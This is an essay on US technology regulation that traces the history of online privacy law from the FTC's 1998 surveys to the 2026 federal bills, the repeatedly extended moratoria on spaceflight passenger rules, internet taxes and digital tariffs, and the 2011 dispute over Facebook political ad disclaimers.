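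The administration was willing to legislate early on intellectual property. It wanted effective copyright, patent and trademark protection online, and was already drafting legislation to carry out two new copyright treaties. Congress passed that legislation, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, in October 1998. The internet was just as new for copyright owners as for people worried about their privacy. One reason to treat the two differently is that copyright had treaties and a long body of law behind it, while Americans had never had a general privacy law. That distinction is reasonable, but it has more to do with politics and legal tradition than with the immaturity of the technology.

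In the privacy section, the administration supported industry's efforts to regulate itself. The administration said that if those efforts did not protect privacy effectively, "we will reevaluate this policy", but it set no deadline and no measure of success. It was firmer about children, who might not understand what they were giving away. It said that without prompt attention to this problem, "government action may be required".

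### The first survey and the children's law

In March 1998, 40 FTC employees spent two weeks checking more than 1,400 websites. In June, the FTC reported that in a sample of 674 representing all US commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it. About 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

The commission also compared the industry's guidelines with four fair information practices:

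- **Notice:** telling people what information a site collects and how it uses it.
- **Choice:** letting people decide whether a company may use their information for anything beyond the original purpose.
- **Access:** letting people see the information and correct it.
- **Security:** taking reasonable steps to keep the information accurate and safe from unauthorised use.

These ideas dated back to a 1973 US government report on the computer databases of the time. The guidelines generally covered notice and some choice, but not access, security or enforcement.

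The results for children were worse. Of 212 children's sites, 89% collected personal information from children, and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. All five commissioners recommended a law. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act was introduced in the Senate on 17 July (ProPublica, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998*) and became law on 21 October as part of a large spending package, less than five months after the FTC's report.

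A children's privacy law was easier to pass than a general one for several reasons. It is hard to argue that a ten-year-old can protect herself by reading a privacy policy. There was also a recent scandal, in which the FTC charged GeoCities, a popular web-hosting service, with passing on children's information without telling them or their parents. Government Technology's *To Regulate or Not to Regulate* reported that the company agreed to seek parents' permission in future. The law was also narrow. It covers only children under 13, although the original bill would have given some protection to everyone under 16 and the FTC had wanted websites to notify the parents of older children.

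The law had drawbacks. It took effect in April 2000, and within weeks the press reported that some small companies had stopped serving children. One lawyer estimated that compliance would cost each of her clients between $60,000 and $100,000 a year. The law applies to sites aimed at children and to operators who actually know that a user is under 13, which gives a general-audience site a reason not to find out users' ages. Many sites ban younger children in their terms of service, and many children lie about their age.

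Some parts of the law have also been easier to update than others. Congress left the details to the FTC, which revised its rules in 2013 to cover photographs, location data and the identifiers used to track people across websites, and revised them again in 2025. But Congress wrote the age limit into the law itself, so only Congress could raise it. The original law left out teenagers, and 28 years later the two chambers still had not agreed on how to protect them. In March 2026 the Senate passed a bill extending protection to teenagers without objection, according to The Washington Times (2026). The House passed a different version that June, but key senators already opposed it, Law360 reported in *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

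### Adults are told to wait

For adults, the FTC gave companies more time. According to the FTC, its chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told a House subcommittee in July 1998 that more government authority "would be appropriate and necessary" unless industry had broad and effective programmes by the end of the year. The commission also described such a law, which would require all commercial websites that collected personal information to follow the four practices.

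At the same hearing, the Online Privacy Alliance, a trade group, responded with a plan for independent bodies to monitor websites and check how they handled complaints, according to InternetNews' *Privacy Alliance Responds to FTC Pressure*. An official of the Direct Marketing Association, whose members sell by mail, telephone and internet, had already said that self-regulation was "the only thing that will work".

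The industry had partly complied when the deadline passed. In 1999 Mary Culnan, a professor at Georgetown University, surveyed 361 busy commercial sites and found that 66% disclosed something about their data practices, but only 10% said something about all four fair information practices. Few sites had joined a seal programme, in which an outside body checks a site's privacy practices and lets it display a badge.

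That July, Pitofsky told Congress that he did not think legislation was necessary "at this time". According to American Banker's *FTC chairman no need for web privacy legislation*, he gave industry a B+ and wanted to stay flexible because the country was "at the dawn of the most impressive new sector of the economy". Thomas Bliley, the Republican chairman of the House Commerce Committee, feared imposing "a static policy on a dynamic and constantly changing industry". The Democrat Edward Markey thought industry deserved "a big fat F". One FTC commissioner, Sheila Anthony, dissented in part because she thought the time might be right for minimum national standards.

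Industry had probably failed to meet the standard the commission set in 1998. But privacy notices had become much more common in a year, and a regulator that ignored this progress would have given companies little reason to keep improving.

### The commission asks for a law

The FTC ran its own survey again in February and March 2000. This table compares the three years:

| Year | Any privacy disclosure, broad sample | Any privacy disclosure, busiest sites | All four practices, broad sample | All four practices, busiest sites |
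|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 14% | 71% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| 1999 | 66% | 93% | 10% | 22% |
| 2000 | 88% | 100% | 20% | 42% |

The rise from 14% to 66% overstates the progress. The broad sample in 1998 represented all commercial sites, while the later ones covered only fairly busy sites (in 2000, those with at least 39,000 visitors a month), which were more likely to have a policy. The busiest sites are a fairer comparison, and they started at 71%.

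The table probably understates the progress on the four practices, because the FTC scored sites more strictly in 2000 than Culnan had. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* gives the 2000 results on the closest equivalent scoring as 25% and 57%. All these figures are based on what websites told their visitors, and nobody checked whether the sites did what they said.

In May 2000 the commission voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law requiring consumer websites to follow all four practices, with an agency writing the detailed rules. The majority wanted Congress to write the law in general, technologically neutral terms, a sensible answer to the worry that rules would soon be outdated.

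Swindle disliked the general terms because he thought Congress would be giving the commission "a blank check" to settle the difficult questions later. A legislator who accepted both objections could hardly write any law, because specific rules go out of date and general ones delegate too much. The children's law suggests that delegating can work, since only the part that Congress left to the FTC stayed up to date.

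Some of Swindle's other criticisms were better. The majority had not estimated what its proposal would cost. It had also judged self-regulation inadequate because self-regulation could not ensure that the whole market would match the best companies, a standard he thought no industry could meet. The majority had also cited a forecast that privacy fears could cost up to $18 billion in online sales by 2002. Swindle looked up the full study and found that the forecast assumed both that industry would do nothing and that the government would pass a privacy law, which would confirm people's fears.

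The second dissenter, Thomas Leary, partly agreed with the majority. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy* (2000), he said he thought a law should usually require only clear notice, and should apply to ordinary shops as well as websites. But he did want a law, and he thought it prudent to hurry the market along. Customers who regret buying a product usually lose no more than the price, but those who regret handing over personal information may suffer for years, because it may have spread and "cannot be retrieved". So four of the five commissioners favoured some kind of legislation, and Swindle opposed it altogether.

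None of the business witnesses at a Senate hearing three days after the report came out asked Congress to do nothing, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*, though Jill Lesser of America Online warned that "sweeping regulatory action" could curb innovation and competition. Companies could also point to real efforts to protect privacy. IBM, Microsoft, Disney and others had promised to require sites carrying their advertisements to post good privacy policies, and more than 2,000 companies had signed up to the Direct Marketing Association's privacy promise.

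The Clinton administration said in 1997 that it would reconsider if self-regulation fell short. When the FTC concluded that it had fallen short, William Daley, the commerce secretary, still opposed a general privacy law for the time being. *Daley and Pitofsky Clash over Internet Privacy* (International Information Programs, 2000) reprints his statement, in which he admitted that there was a "free rider" problem. The FTC could prosecute a company for breaking its own privacy promises, but not a company that had made none. This seriously weakened the case for waiting, because the companies most in need of regulation had the least reason to join a voluntary scheme, and more time would not change that. Daley did want immediate laws on financial privacy, medical records and genetic discrimination.

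### "Too soon" in 2001

Congress passed no general privacy law in 2000, an election year. By the autumn of 2001 the country had a new president, the FTC had a new chairman, Timothy Muris, and the attacks of 11 September had turned public attention to security. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (2001), Muris effectively withdrew the commission's request. He said there were good arguments for a privacy law, but "it is too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation".

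One of his reasons was that a 1999 law requiring banks and other financial companies to send customers privacy notices had produced "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices". Another was that an FTC advisory committee had failed to agree on what reasonable access to personal data meant. Like Leary, he doubted that websites should face different rules from shops, and he wanted better data on costs and benefits.

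Muris also argued that the internet's slowing growth made it more important to understand the cost of a law. Two years earlier, Pitofsky and Bliley had urged restraint because the industry was changing so fast. Each concern is reasonable on its own, but if fast and slow growth are both reasons to wait, regulators cannot use the growth rate to decide when to stop waiting.

He said, "We need more law enforcement, not more laws", and planned to increase the resources for privacy work by half. He also proposed a national list of people whom telemarketers could not call, which the FTC opened in 2003. Critics accepted most of this but again raised the problem of free riders, saying that enforcement without a new law would penalise companies that had already adopted good practices, according to Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked*.

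### Twenty-five years of federal bills

In 2000 Senator John Kerry questioned whether Congress could regulate something that was still developing so rapidly. Senator Ernest Hollings got an online privacy bill through committee in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. Kerry sponsored a privacy bill with John McCain in 2011, and it failed too.

Meanwhile, the states passed their own laws. From 2004, California required commercial websites to post a privacy policy, and in practice the requirement covered any national company with Californian customers. In 2018 it passed a much broader law that let people see their data, delete it and opt out of its sale. A property developer had collected enough signatures to put a stricter version on the ballot, and legislators rushed the law through in about a week so that he would withdraw his measure. By June 2026, 22 states had privacy laws, according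 to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

The European Union had acted earlier, adopting a data protection directive in 1995, when few Europeans were online. The directive restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection. In 2000 the United States negotiated an arrangement that let American companies promise to follow European principles and relied on the FTC to punish those that lied. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the arrangement in 2015. The Commission had proposed a stricter replacement for the directive, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2012. It passed despite heavy lobbying by technology companies against parts of it, and took effect in 2018, long after Google and Facebook had become powerful. Economists have since measured its costs, especially for smaller firms.

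Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi of California objected that it did not guarantee the same protection as her state's law, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. The full House never voted on the bill. A compromise that Cantwell helped write failed in 2024, when a House committee cancelled its vote at the last minute.

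As of late 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy law. Cedar Republican's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), an article supplied by a compliance company, counts 49 federal privacy bills by September. The main Republican proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would let people correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee considering the bill, said the United States was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Few people can still argue that the commercial internet is too young to regulate, so supporters of light regulation now tend to cite international competition.

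The most persistent dispute is about pre-emption. Companies want one national standard to replace state laws, but many Democrats refuse to give up strong state laws for a weaker federal one. At a hearing in June 2026, Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the SECURE Data Act would take away Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. The parties also disagree about whether individuals should be able to sue. The bill leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general.

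A third argument concerns data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect no more data than it needs. The bill requires this, but what counts as needed depends on the purposes the company itself discloses. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told the hearing that companies could therefore continue much as before by describing their practices in policies that few people read.

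Whether a federal law should override state laws was already an issue in 2000, when there were few state internet privacy laws. Each new state law since then has increased the number of people who would lose something under a weaker national standard. This form of entrenchment is unexpected because business groups that had resisted federal rules now want a federal law, and some of the fiercest opponents of recent bills are privacy campaigners.

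### The growth of American internet companies

Defenders of restraint can point to Amazon, Google and Facebook, which grew from small American start-ups into some of the most valuable companies in the world, while Europe produced nothing comparable. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that much of this success was due to American law, because it limited internet companies' liability for what their users did and imposed few privacy requirements on them.

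The case is strongest for Section 230. A website that carries millions of reviews or videos cannot check each one for defamation, and a start-up could not survive many lawsuits. A different rule could easily have led sites to remove far more material or refuse posts from the public altogether.

The argument is weaker for privacy. American companies came to dominate the European market too, where the 1995 directive applied, although European regulators enforced it rather weakly. The United States also had a huge market with one main language, plenty of venture capital, leading universities and decades of government-funded computer research. Amazon and eBay started before the 1997 Framework. China developed its own internet giants while strictly controlling what people could post, though it also shut out many American competitors. Comparing whole countries cannot separate the effect of privacy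 law from that of other differences between them.

In 2000 the FTC majority proposed a law requiring notice, choice, access and security, and many of the busiest sites said they already provided most of these. The fact that companies grew without this law does not show that it would have stopped their growth. A strict ban on using personal data for advertising would probably have cost Google and Facebook a lot of money, but the FTC majority had not proposed one.

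The growth of electronic commerce does count against the majority's warning that it would not reach its full potential unless a law reassured consumers. People kept telling pollsters that they worried about privacy, but they kept shopping online. Leary had warned about this gap between what consumers say and what they buy.

### How the four predictions fared

Waiting did bring evidence, largely because the FTC collected it. The surveys showed that the threat of a law could get companies to post notices, but that few would adopt all four practices voluntarily. This evidence was new, and it changed the decision for a majority of commissioners. The evidence Muris wanted in 2001, on what a privacy law would cost, was harder to get by waiting because it came mostly from places that had passed one.

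Europe was still able to tighten its privacy law after the industry had become powerful, and 22 states passed laws of their own, but Congress has failed to pass one in the 26 years since the FTC asked it to act. It is unclear how much of that failure was due to waiting, because a law requiring all four practices might well have lost in 2000 too. A law requiring clear notice had a better chance, since most senators at the May 2000 hearing seemed interested in at least that. The state laws are the best evidence that delay made a federal law harder to pass, because they did not exist in 2000 and legislators have cited them when blocking federal bills. They also give many Americans the protection that Congress failed to provide.

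The harm is hard to total. By October 2001 the FTC had received more than 100,000 complaints and inquiries about identity theft, but thieves also steal information offline, such as from letterboxes. In 2017 hackers took data on about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau that federal privacy and security rules already covered. Not all such losses can therefore be blamed on the lack of a general law. But Leary's point still holds where personal information has leaked, and compensation cannot make it private again.

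Early rules did some damage, though not much of it lasted. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act drove some small companies out of the children's market and encouraged larger ones not to ask users' ages. The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online, but courts blocked that provision within months and the Supreme Court struck it down in 1997.

The prediction that privacy rules would soon be outdated looks poor. The SECURE Data Act's rights to notice, correction, deletion and opting out closely resemble what the FTC proposed in 2000. But a law from 2000 would have relied heavily on notices, and Fitzgerald told the 2026 hearing that few consumers read them. Cliff Bentz, a Republican congressman, said there that he often scrolls quickly through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes". Such a law might therefore have been easy to keep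 up to date but done little to protect consumers.

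## Temporary legal bans on regulation and how often they were extended

The FTC's 1998 deadline on privacy was not binding, and the agency's chairman could give companies more time. In other cases, governments acted on the claim that it was too early to regulate by formally banning regulation, taxes or tariffs until a set date. If the claim was right, people would use the time to learn, and the ban would end once they had learned enough.

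The longest test of a temporary ban on regulation is in private spaceflight, where Congress suspended most passenger-safety rules in 2004. Two bans from 1998, on internet taxes and digital tariffs, are useful comparisons. In 2025, members of Congress proposed a similar moratorium on state AI laws.

### The 2004 spaceflight law

In June 2004 Scaled Composites' SpaceShipOne made the first private flight to carry a person into space. That December the US Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act. The act gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authority over the safety of people aboard private spacecraft, but barred it from using most of that authority for eight years. The industry calls this the learning period.

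Under the ban, the FAA can still regulate to protect people on the ground. It licenses every launch, and it sets training and medical requirements for crews because a crew's mistakes could endanger the public. But it cannot require a stronger seat or a better fire extinguisher just to protect the passengers.

Passengers get informed consent instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025), a company must tell passengers in writing about the risks of launch and re-entry, the safety record of the vehicle, and the fact that the government has not certified it. Passengers also waive legal claims against the company and the government. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent*, a campaign paper, compares space travel to skydiving and cave diving, which adults may choose to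 do. The comparison is fair, except that skydivers can look up the results of millions of jumps, while a space company with a dozen flights can't tell its customers much about how likely an accident is.

Under an exception in the law, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on board, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of death or serious injury. It must describe the incident when it issues the rule. It therefore cannot ban a feature merely because its engineers think the feature is dangerous.

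One accident has clearly met this test. In October 2014 SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites had developed for Virgin Galactic, broke up during a test flight over California, killing the co-pilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The co-pilot had unlocked the movable tail too early, and investigators criticised Scaled Composites for not protecting the craft against a single human error. They made eight recommendations to the FAA but did not ask for new regulations, and the FAA did not issue any new regulations.

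The Alliance for Space Development argues that the FAA needs no further authority since it has not used the authority it has. But the exception lets the FAA act only after something has gone wrong. The learning period prevented it from making general rules in advance, such as a rule that no single pilot error may destroy the vehicle.

### Seven extensions

Congress has extended the learning period at least seven times.

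| Extended in | New end date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | October 2015 | Too few flights to base rules on |
| November 2015 | October 2023 | Still too few flights; time for voluntary standards |
| Autumn 2023 | 1 January 2024 | Stopgap |
| December 2023 | 9 March 2024 | Stopgap |
| March 2024 | 11 May 2024 | Stopgap |
| May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | Time for Congress to pass a new space law |
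| December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Industry wanted time to mature and agree on standards |

SpaceNews (2023) attributes the early extensions to a shortage of flights, and the FAA did license or permit only 15 commercial human spaceflights from 2004 to 2020, followed by 27 between January 2021 and June 2024. Supporters of the 2004 law had expected passenger flights to begin almost immediately, but the engineering proved harder than they thought and the 2008 financial crisis reduced funding. The Alliance for Space Development wants the learning period to last until at least 2029, so that Congress gets the eight years of passenger flights it originally expected. This is a good argument, but it implies that Congress should have measured the learning period in flights from the start instead of setting a calendar date every time.

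The three stopgaps had little to do with spaceflight. Congress was late in passing a large aviation law and kept extending the learning period along with other expiring provisions. The law passed in May 2024 and extended the period to the end of the year, to give Congress time for a separate bill on commercial space, according to the National Space Society's *NSS and Space Frontier Foundation Support Space Legislation Bill H.R. 3965*. A House committee had already approved such a bill that would have extended the period by eight years, but it did not become law. In December, Congress put a three-year extension into the annual defence act.

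The 2015 extension was the most carefully designed. Congress ordered the FAA to report every 30 months on the industry's voluntary safety standards and to identify "key industry metrics" that might show when the industry and the regulator were ready for a new safety system. Congress also ordered an independent study.

### RAND looks for a measure of readiness

The FAA hired the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, to carry out the study. RAND did the work between May and December 2022 and published it as *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023). The researchers read the published research and data and interviewed officials, companies, outside experts and bodies that write technical standards, none of whom are named in the report. They also adapted a framework from the energy sector for judging whether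 a technology is ready for regulation. Its criteria include whether rules could support both safety and technical progress, and whether they would be politically acceptable.

Congress wanted to know how far the industry had progressed on the FAA's measures of readiness, which the agency had published in 2017. They fell into three groups:

- **The industry:** why people fly, how many companies there are, and how safe they are.
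- **The industry's own safety system:** whether companies report problems, agree on standards and check that they follow them.
- **The regulator:** its legal authority and its expertise.

Ligor and colleagues found that they could not apply many of these measures. One was how much people fly "as part of their occupation", but the FAA had not said whether this includes pilots. Another was how much evidence there was of unsafe operations, but the FAA had not defined "unsafe". In many cases the FAA had not specified who would collect the data or how, and it had set no target for any measure. One measure of the FAA's readiness was the status of the learning period, so the ban itself counted as a reason the FAA was not ready for it to end.

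Several interviewees thought the FAA might have been vague on purpose. The agency had written that it wanted to give Congress "maximum flexibility". When it consulted people about the measures in 2016 and 2017, most showed little interest in committing in advance to a target that would trigger regulation.

The second problem was that companies treat their safety data as proprietary, which better definitions would not have solved. Standards bodies had published 20 standards related to commercial spaceflight, but RAND could not check which companies followed them. In 2023 the FAA explained to Congress, in *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, why companies had not set up a voluntary system for reporting safety problems. Spacecraft companies lack the legal protection that airlines have when they share safety data with the government. They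 also worry that reporting a problem could put off investors, and that a lesson one company spent money to learn would help its rivals. As a result, what companies learned from their flights largely stayed inside each company, and regulators could not use it to write rules for the whole industry.

RAND's interviewees also struggled to say exactly when the industry would be mature enough to regulate. Companies build very different vehicles. SpaceShipTwo is a winged craft released from an aircraft, while SpaceX launches a capsule on a rocket. Some firms have flown many times, and others are still designing their first vehicle. One government official asked how anyone could regulate something that did not exist yet, much as LeCun later did about AI. Ligor and colleagues note, however, that according to some research on machine design, engineers can develop safety standards alongside the machine.

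Most interviewees did not think all regulation should start at the same point. Several thought the FAA could reasonably start with data-reporting requirements and general standards for fire suppression, emergency exits and crew restraints. Detailed rules on vehicle design seemed premature to them because designs were still changing. This distinction is more useful than a yes-or-no answer to whether it is too early to regulate, but the learning period did not allow for it, because the period suspended the simple rules along with the difficult ones.

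RAND advised Congress to let the ban expire in October 2023, even though voluntary standards had made limited progress and nobody could apply the measures of readiness. It wanted the FAA to have more money and staff and to keep working with industry on standards. It did not propose particular rules or say when the FAA should issue them. According to SpaceNews, RAND reasoned in part that a gradual start would be better than having Congress rush to regulate after a fatal accident.

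### The regulator says yes, the industry says no

The FAA reported in 2019 that neither it nor the industry was ready for regulation. By 2023 three companies were flying people, and the agency had changed its mind. It proposed performance-based rules, which set a required result and let each company decide how to achieve it.

In April 2023, the FAA set up an industry advisory committee on passenger safety, and it expected to produce a final rule about five years after the committee started. If the ban had ended on time that October, the FAA could only have begun proposing rules, and companies would still have faced no binding passenger-safety rules until about 2028.

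The industry's representatives on another FAA advisory body, the Commercial Space Transportation Advisory Committee, opposed this. Its members included every company flying people from the United States, and they agreed unanimously that the learning period was crucial. The committee thought the industry would not be ready until flights were routine and frequent, which "could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned in 2023 that early rules could "risk freezing the industry at an early stage" and slow the development of safer technology. He also said the FAA's space office was overwhelmed by its existing work. Congress's auditors found in 2024 that the office had trouble filling vacancies.

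The staff shortage was a real problem, but it justified hiring people as much as extending the ban. The warning about freezing designs applies mostly to detailed technical requirements. A performance rule would restrict designs less, but a badly chosen one could still favour one type of vehicle over another.

Companies wanted to agree on voluntary standards before the FAA regulated. The FAA replied that companies had written so few standards partly because they had no rules that standards could help them meet. RAND did not find that the ban itself had helped the industry develop standards.

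The committee that the FAA set up in 2023 reported in April 2025, after Congress had extended the ban to 2028. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (2026), the committee concluded that the existing arrangements were appropriate because the industry "remains in an early development phase". It also argued that standards had developed slowly because the industry had grown so little, and recommended a new list of readiness indicators.

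The learning period did not change in 2026 and still runs to 1 January 2028, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed in November. The FAA now has no formal body to advise it on the subject, because the 2023 committee finished its work and the FAA closed the older one in 2025. A November 2026 press release from the U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, announced looser rules for launch and re-entry, a larger overhaul in 2027 and more hiring for the FAA's space office. These changes concern launch licensing and do not affect the learning period.

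Even if Congress lets the ban expire in 2028, passengers will probably wait a few more years for any rules. The FAA estimated that the process would take five years, and the committee used two of them. If the remaining steps take three years and the FAA does not start them before the ban expires, a final rule would arrive in about 2031, 27 years after the original law.

### What 51 flights can show

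By May 2025 the FAA had licensed or permitted 51 commercial human spaceflight missions. No passenger, government astronaut or member of the public had died, and in November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still reported no deaths of tourists or government astronauts. The 2014 test flight was the only catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital launches, a rate of 2.8%. The remaining missions were orbital, and none failed catastrophically.

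Thirty-six suborbital launches are too few to establish much about the risk. If every launch carried the same risk, one failure in 36 would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 7. A passenger might accept a risk at the low end of that range but not at the high end. The launches also involved different vehicles, and some were early tests, so the record is an even weaker guide to the risk of any particular craft's next flight.

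A higher standard would require far more flights. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to show, by analysing their designs, that the chance of losing a crew is no more than 1 in 270. To show this from flight results alone, with 95% confidence, a company would need about 800 flights in a row without losing a crew. The whole industry was making roughly ten flights a year by 2025, and at that rate 800 flights would take about 80 years. The industry's estimate of decades is therefore realistic if regulators must wait for statistics. But NASA set its requirement without waiting for them, and a safety rule can likewise rest on engineering analysis and on what went wrong in earlier spacecraft.

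SpaceX's capsule also carries NASA astronauts, so it had to meet NASA's safety requirements. Its good record in orbit is therefore poor evidence of how companies behave without government standards. The suborbital flights of Virgin Galactic and Blue Origin, which include the fatal accident, are better evidence.

The harm done during the learning period has been small. The few people who have flown were adults who had been warned of the risks. This makes the ban easier to defend than a similar ban would be for a technology that endangers people who never agreed to use it. It is harder to tell whether the ban helped the industry, because no comparable country imposed strict passenger rules on similar companies over the same period.

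### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

The Clinton White House's 1997 Framework called for protecting online commerce from new taxes and tariffs. In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred state and local governments from taxing internet access for three years. It also banned taxes that singled out online commerce or taxed the same online sale twice. States that already taxed internet access could continue. The law did not exempt online purchases from ordinary sales tax, although other legal limits often made it hard for states to collect that tax from distant sellers.

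Congress intended to use the three years to study how to tax the internet, and it created a commission of 19 people from government and business to do so. The commission could make formal recommendations only by a two-thirds majority, which it failed to reach on the main questions. Its report in 2000 instead contained proposals that had only a simple majority, including a permanent ban on taxing internet access.

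Congress renewed the moratorium in 2001, 2004 and 2007. The first two renewals came late, so the moratorium lapsed for about five weeks in 2001 and for more than a year before the 2004 renewal. The 2007 renewal lasted seven years, and several short extensions followed. Congress made the moratorium permanent in February 2016, and the exception for the older state taxes ended in 2020.

By 2016 it was hard to argue that the internet was too new to tax. Supporters of the ban mostly said that taxes would make access less affordable, an argument that applies however old the technology is. They may have been right, and a legislature is entitled to keep a temporary policy that it thinks has worked well. But the change ended a source of revenue for the states that had relied on the exception, which they had been allowed to do for two decades under a law originally meant to last three years.

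### The moratorium on digital tariffs

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. This moratorium came to cover products such as software and films that customers download instead of buying on a disc. The members set up a work programme to study electronic commerce that September, and they regularly renewed the moratorium at their ministerial conferences, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026).

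Members never agreed on what counted as an electronic transmission. Some thought the ban covered the film or program itself, and others only the act of sending it. Several developing countries complained that they were losing revenue as trade moved from physical goods to downloads, and economists disagreed widely about how much. Defenders of the moratorium replied that tariffs would raise prices for consumers and small businesses that bought software from abroad.

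In March 2026 ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, and failed to agree on another extension. The moratorium expired at the end of the month, for the first time since 1998, as the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) reported. The dispute was about how long an extension should last. The US government wanted a permanent ban, as did American business, whose main lobby group, the US Chamber of Commerce, sent a delegation to press for it (Icso, 2026). The Office of the US Trade Representative blamed Brazil and Turkey for blocking a compromise extension to the end of 2030 (*Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). Delegates from Africa, Asia and South America told the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the moratorium, that the American demand for a permanent ban was largely responsible for the failure.

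The ban has partly survived in another form. A group of countries decided to put into effect a separate 2024 agreement on electronic commerce, which forbids such duties among its members, according to Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial*. At a WTO meeting in October 2026, the United States criticised the organisation's head for accepting the formal deposit of this agreement, and the European Union defended her, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported. The meeting made no decision on the lapsed moratorium, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

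### Deadlines without a test of maturity

In all three cases, legislators set an end date without agreeing on what would show that the technology had matured. They therefore had to vote again at each deadline with no standard for deciding. Congress had never said how many spaceflights would be enough, so in 2012 and 2015 it could say there had been too few. By 2024 there had been many more, but the industry could still call itself immature.

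Whether a ban was extended depended heavily on the voting rules. Both American bans would have ended if Congress had done nothing, which ought to have favoured the people who wanted to regulate or tax. But Congress could attach an extension to a large bill that had to pass for other reasons, and few members would vote against a defence act over a provision on space tourism. The WTO works by consensus, so a couple of governments could stop a renewal. This rule explains the end of the tariff ban better than any discovery about digital trade does.

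The bans also gained defenders among businesses that benefited from the absence of tariffs. It is less clear that waiting made rules for spaceflight harder to pass. Congress had chosen not to allow those rules in 2004, when the industry had hardly any customers, so its refusal 20 years later is weak evidence that waiting strengthened opposition to them.

Congress could have tied the learning period to a number of passenger flights, or required companies to share safety data in return for it. An agreed standard would have made clear what Congress was waiting for, though it would not have guaranteed a result, as the FTC's privacy deadline showed. The 2015 law made a start by requiring the reports and the RAND study, but the December 2024 extension required no new reports.

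## Social media, 2004 to the present

Congress mostly left social media companies alone while they grew, though it never formally banned regulating them. Facebook opened in 2004 and had a billion monthly users by 2012. Section 230 protected it from most lawsuits over what its users posted, and the 1998 children's privacy law covered only users under 13.

Two disputes followed, one over political advertising and one over children's safety. The advertising dispute is easier to trace because one agency handled it and kept a public record from the first request to the final rule.

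### Facebook asks for an exemption

American election law requires many political advertisements to carry a disclaimer saying who paid for the ad and whether a candidate approved it. In 2002 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the requirement, exempted almost everything on the internet, but a federal court rejected that blanket exemption two years later. In 2006 the commission extended the requirement to ads that someone pays to place on another person's website. It kept exceptions for small items such as badges, and for media where a disclaimer would be impracticable, such as skywriting.

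In April 2011 Facebook asked the commission to confirm that its ads qualified for these exceptions. A standard Facebook ad allowed 25 characters in the title and 135 in the body, beside a thumbnail picture. The commission had already excused 160-character text messages in 2002, and in 2010 it cleared Google's even shorter search ads, which linked to a page with the full disclaimer. Facebook offered no such link and wanted an exemption without conditions, according to CNN's *Facebook sought exception from political ad disclaimer rules in 2011* (2017).

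One draft of the commission's answer would have let campaigns put the disclaimer on the page an ad linked to. Facebook's lawyers objected in *Comment on Draft AO 2011-09 (Facebook)* (Elias, Gordon and Berkon, 2011) that a campaign might then be unable to link to a newspaper's endorsement or to a fundraising page run by someone else. They predicted "devastating consequences for upstart challengers" and named a candidate who raised all his online money through such a page. The complaint was reasonable, though clearer wording could have dealt with it. The Republican National Committee also supported an exemption, so the pressure for one did not come only from technology companies.

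On 15 June 2011 the commissioners split 3–3 on two drafts. They needed four votes to issue an opinion, so Smith (2011), in *Advisory Opinion Request 2011-09*, told Facebook that they would not issue one. *Regulating the "Most Accessible Marketplace of Ideas in History"*, an article in the California Law Review, gives each side's reasons. Three commissioners thought no physical or technological limit forced Facebook to keep its ads so short, since it could enlarge them or add a link. The other three thought the commission should accept a company's existing advertising format.

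Facebook had formally lost, and political advertisers were still subject to the 2006 rule, but the company started selling political ads without disclaimers. Ann Ravel, a former commissioner, told CNN that experienced lawyers treat a tie as an exemption, because the three commissioners who favoured the exemption will also vote against enforcement.

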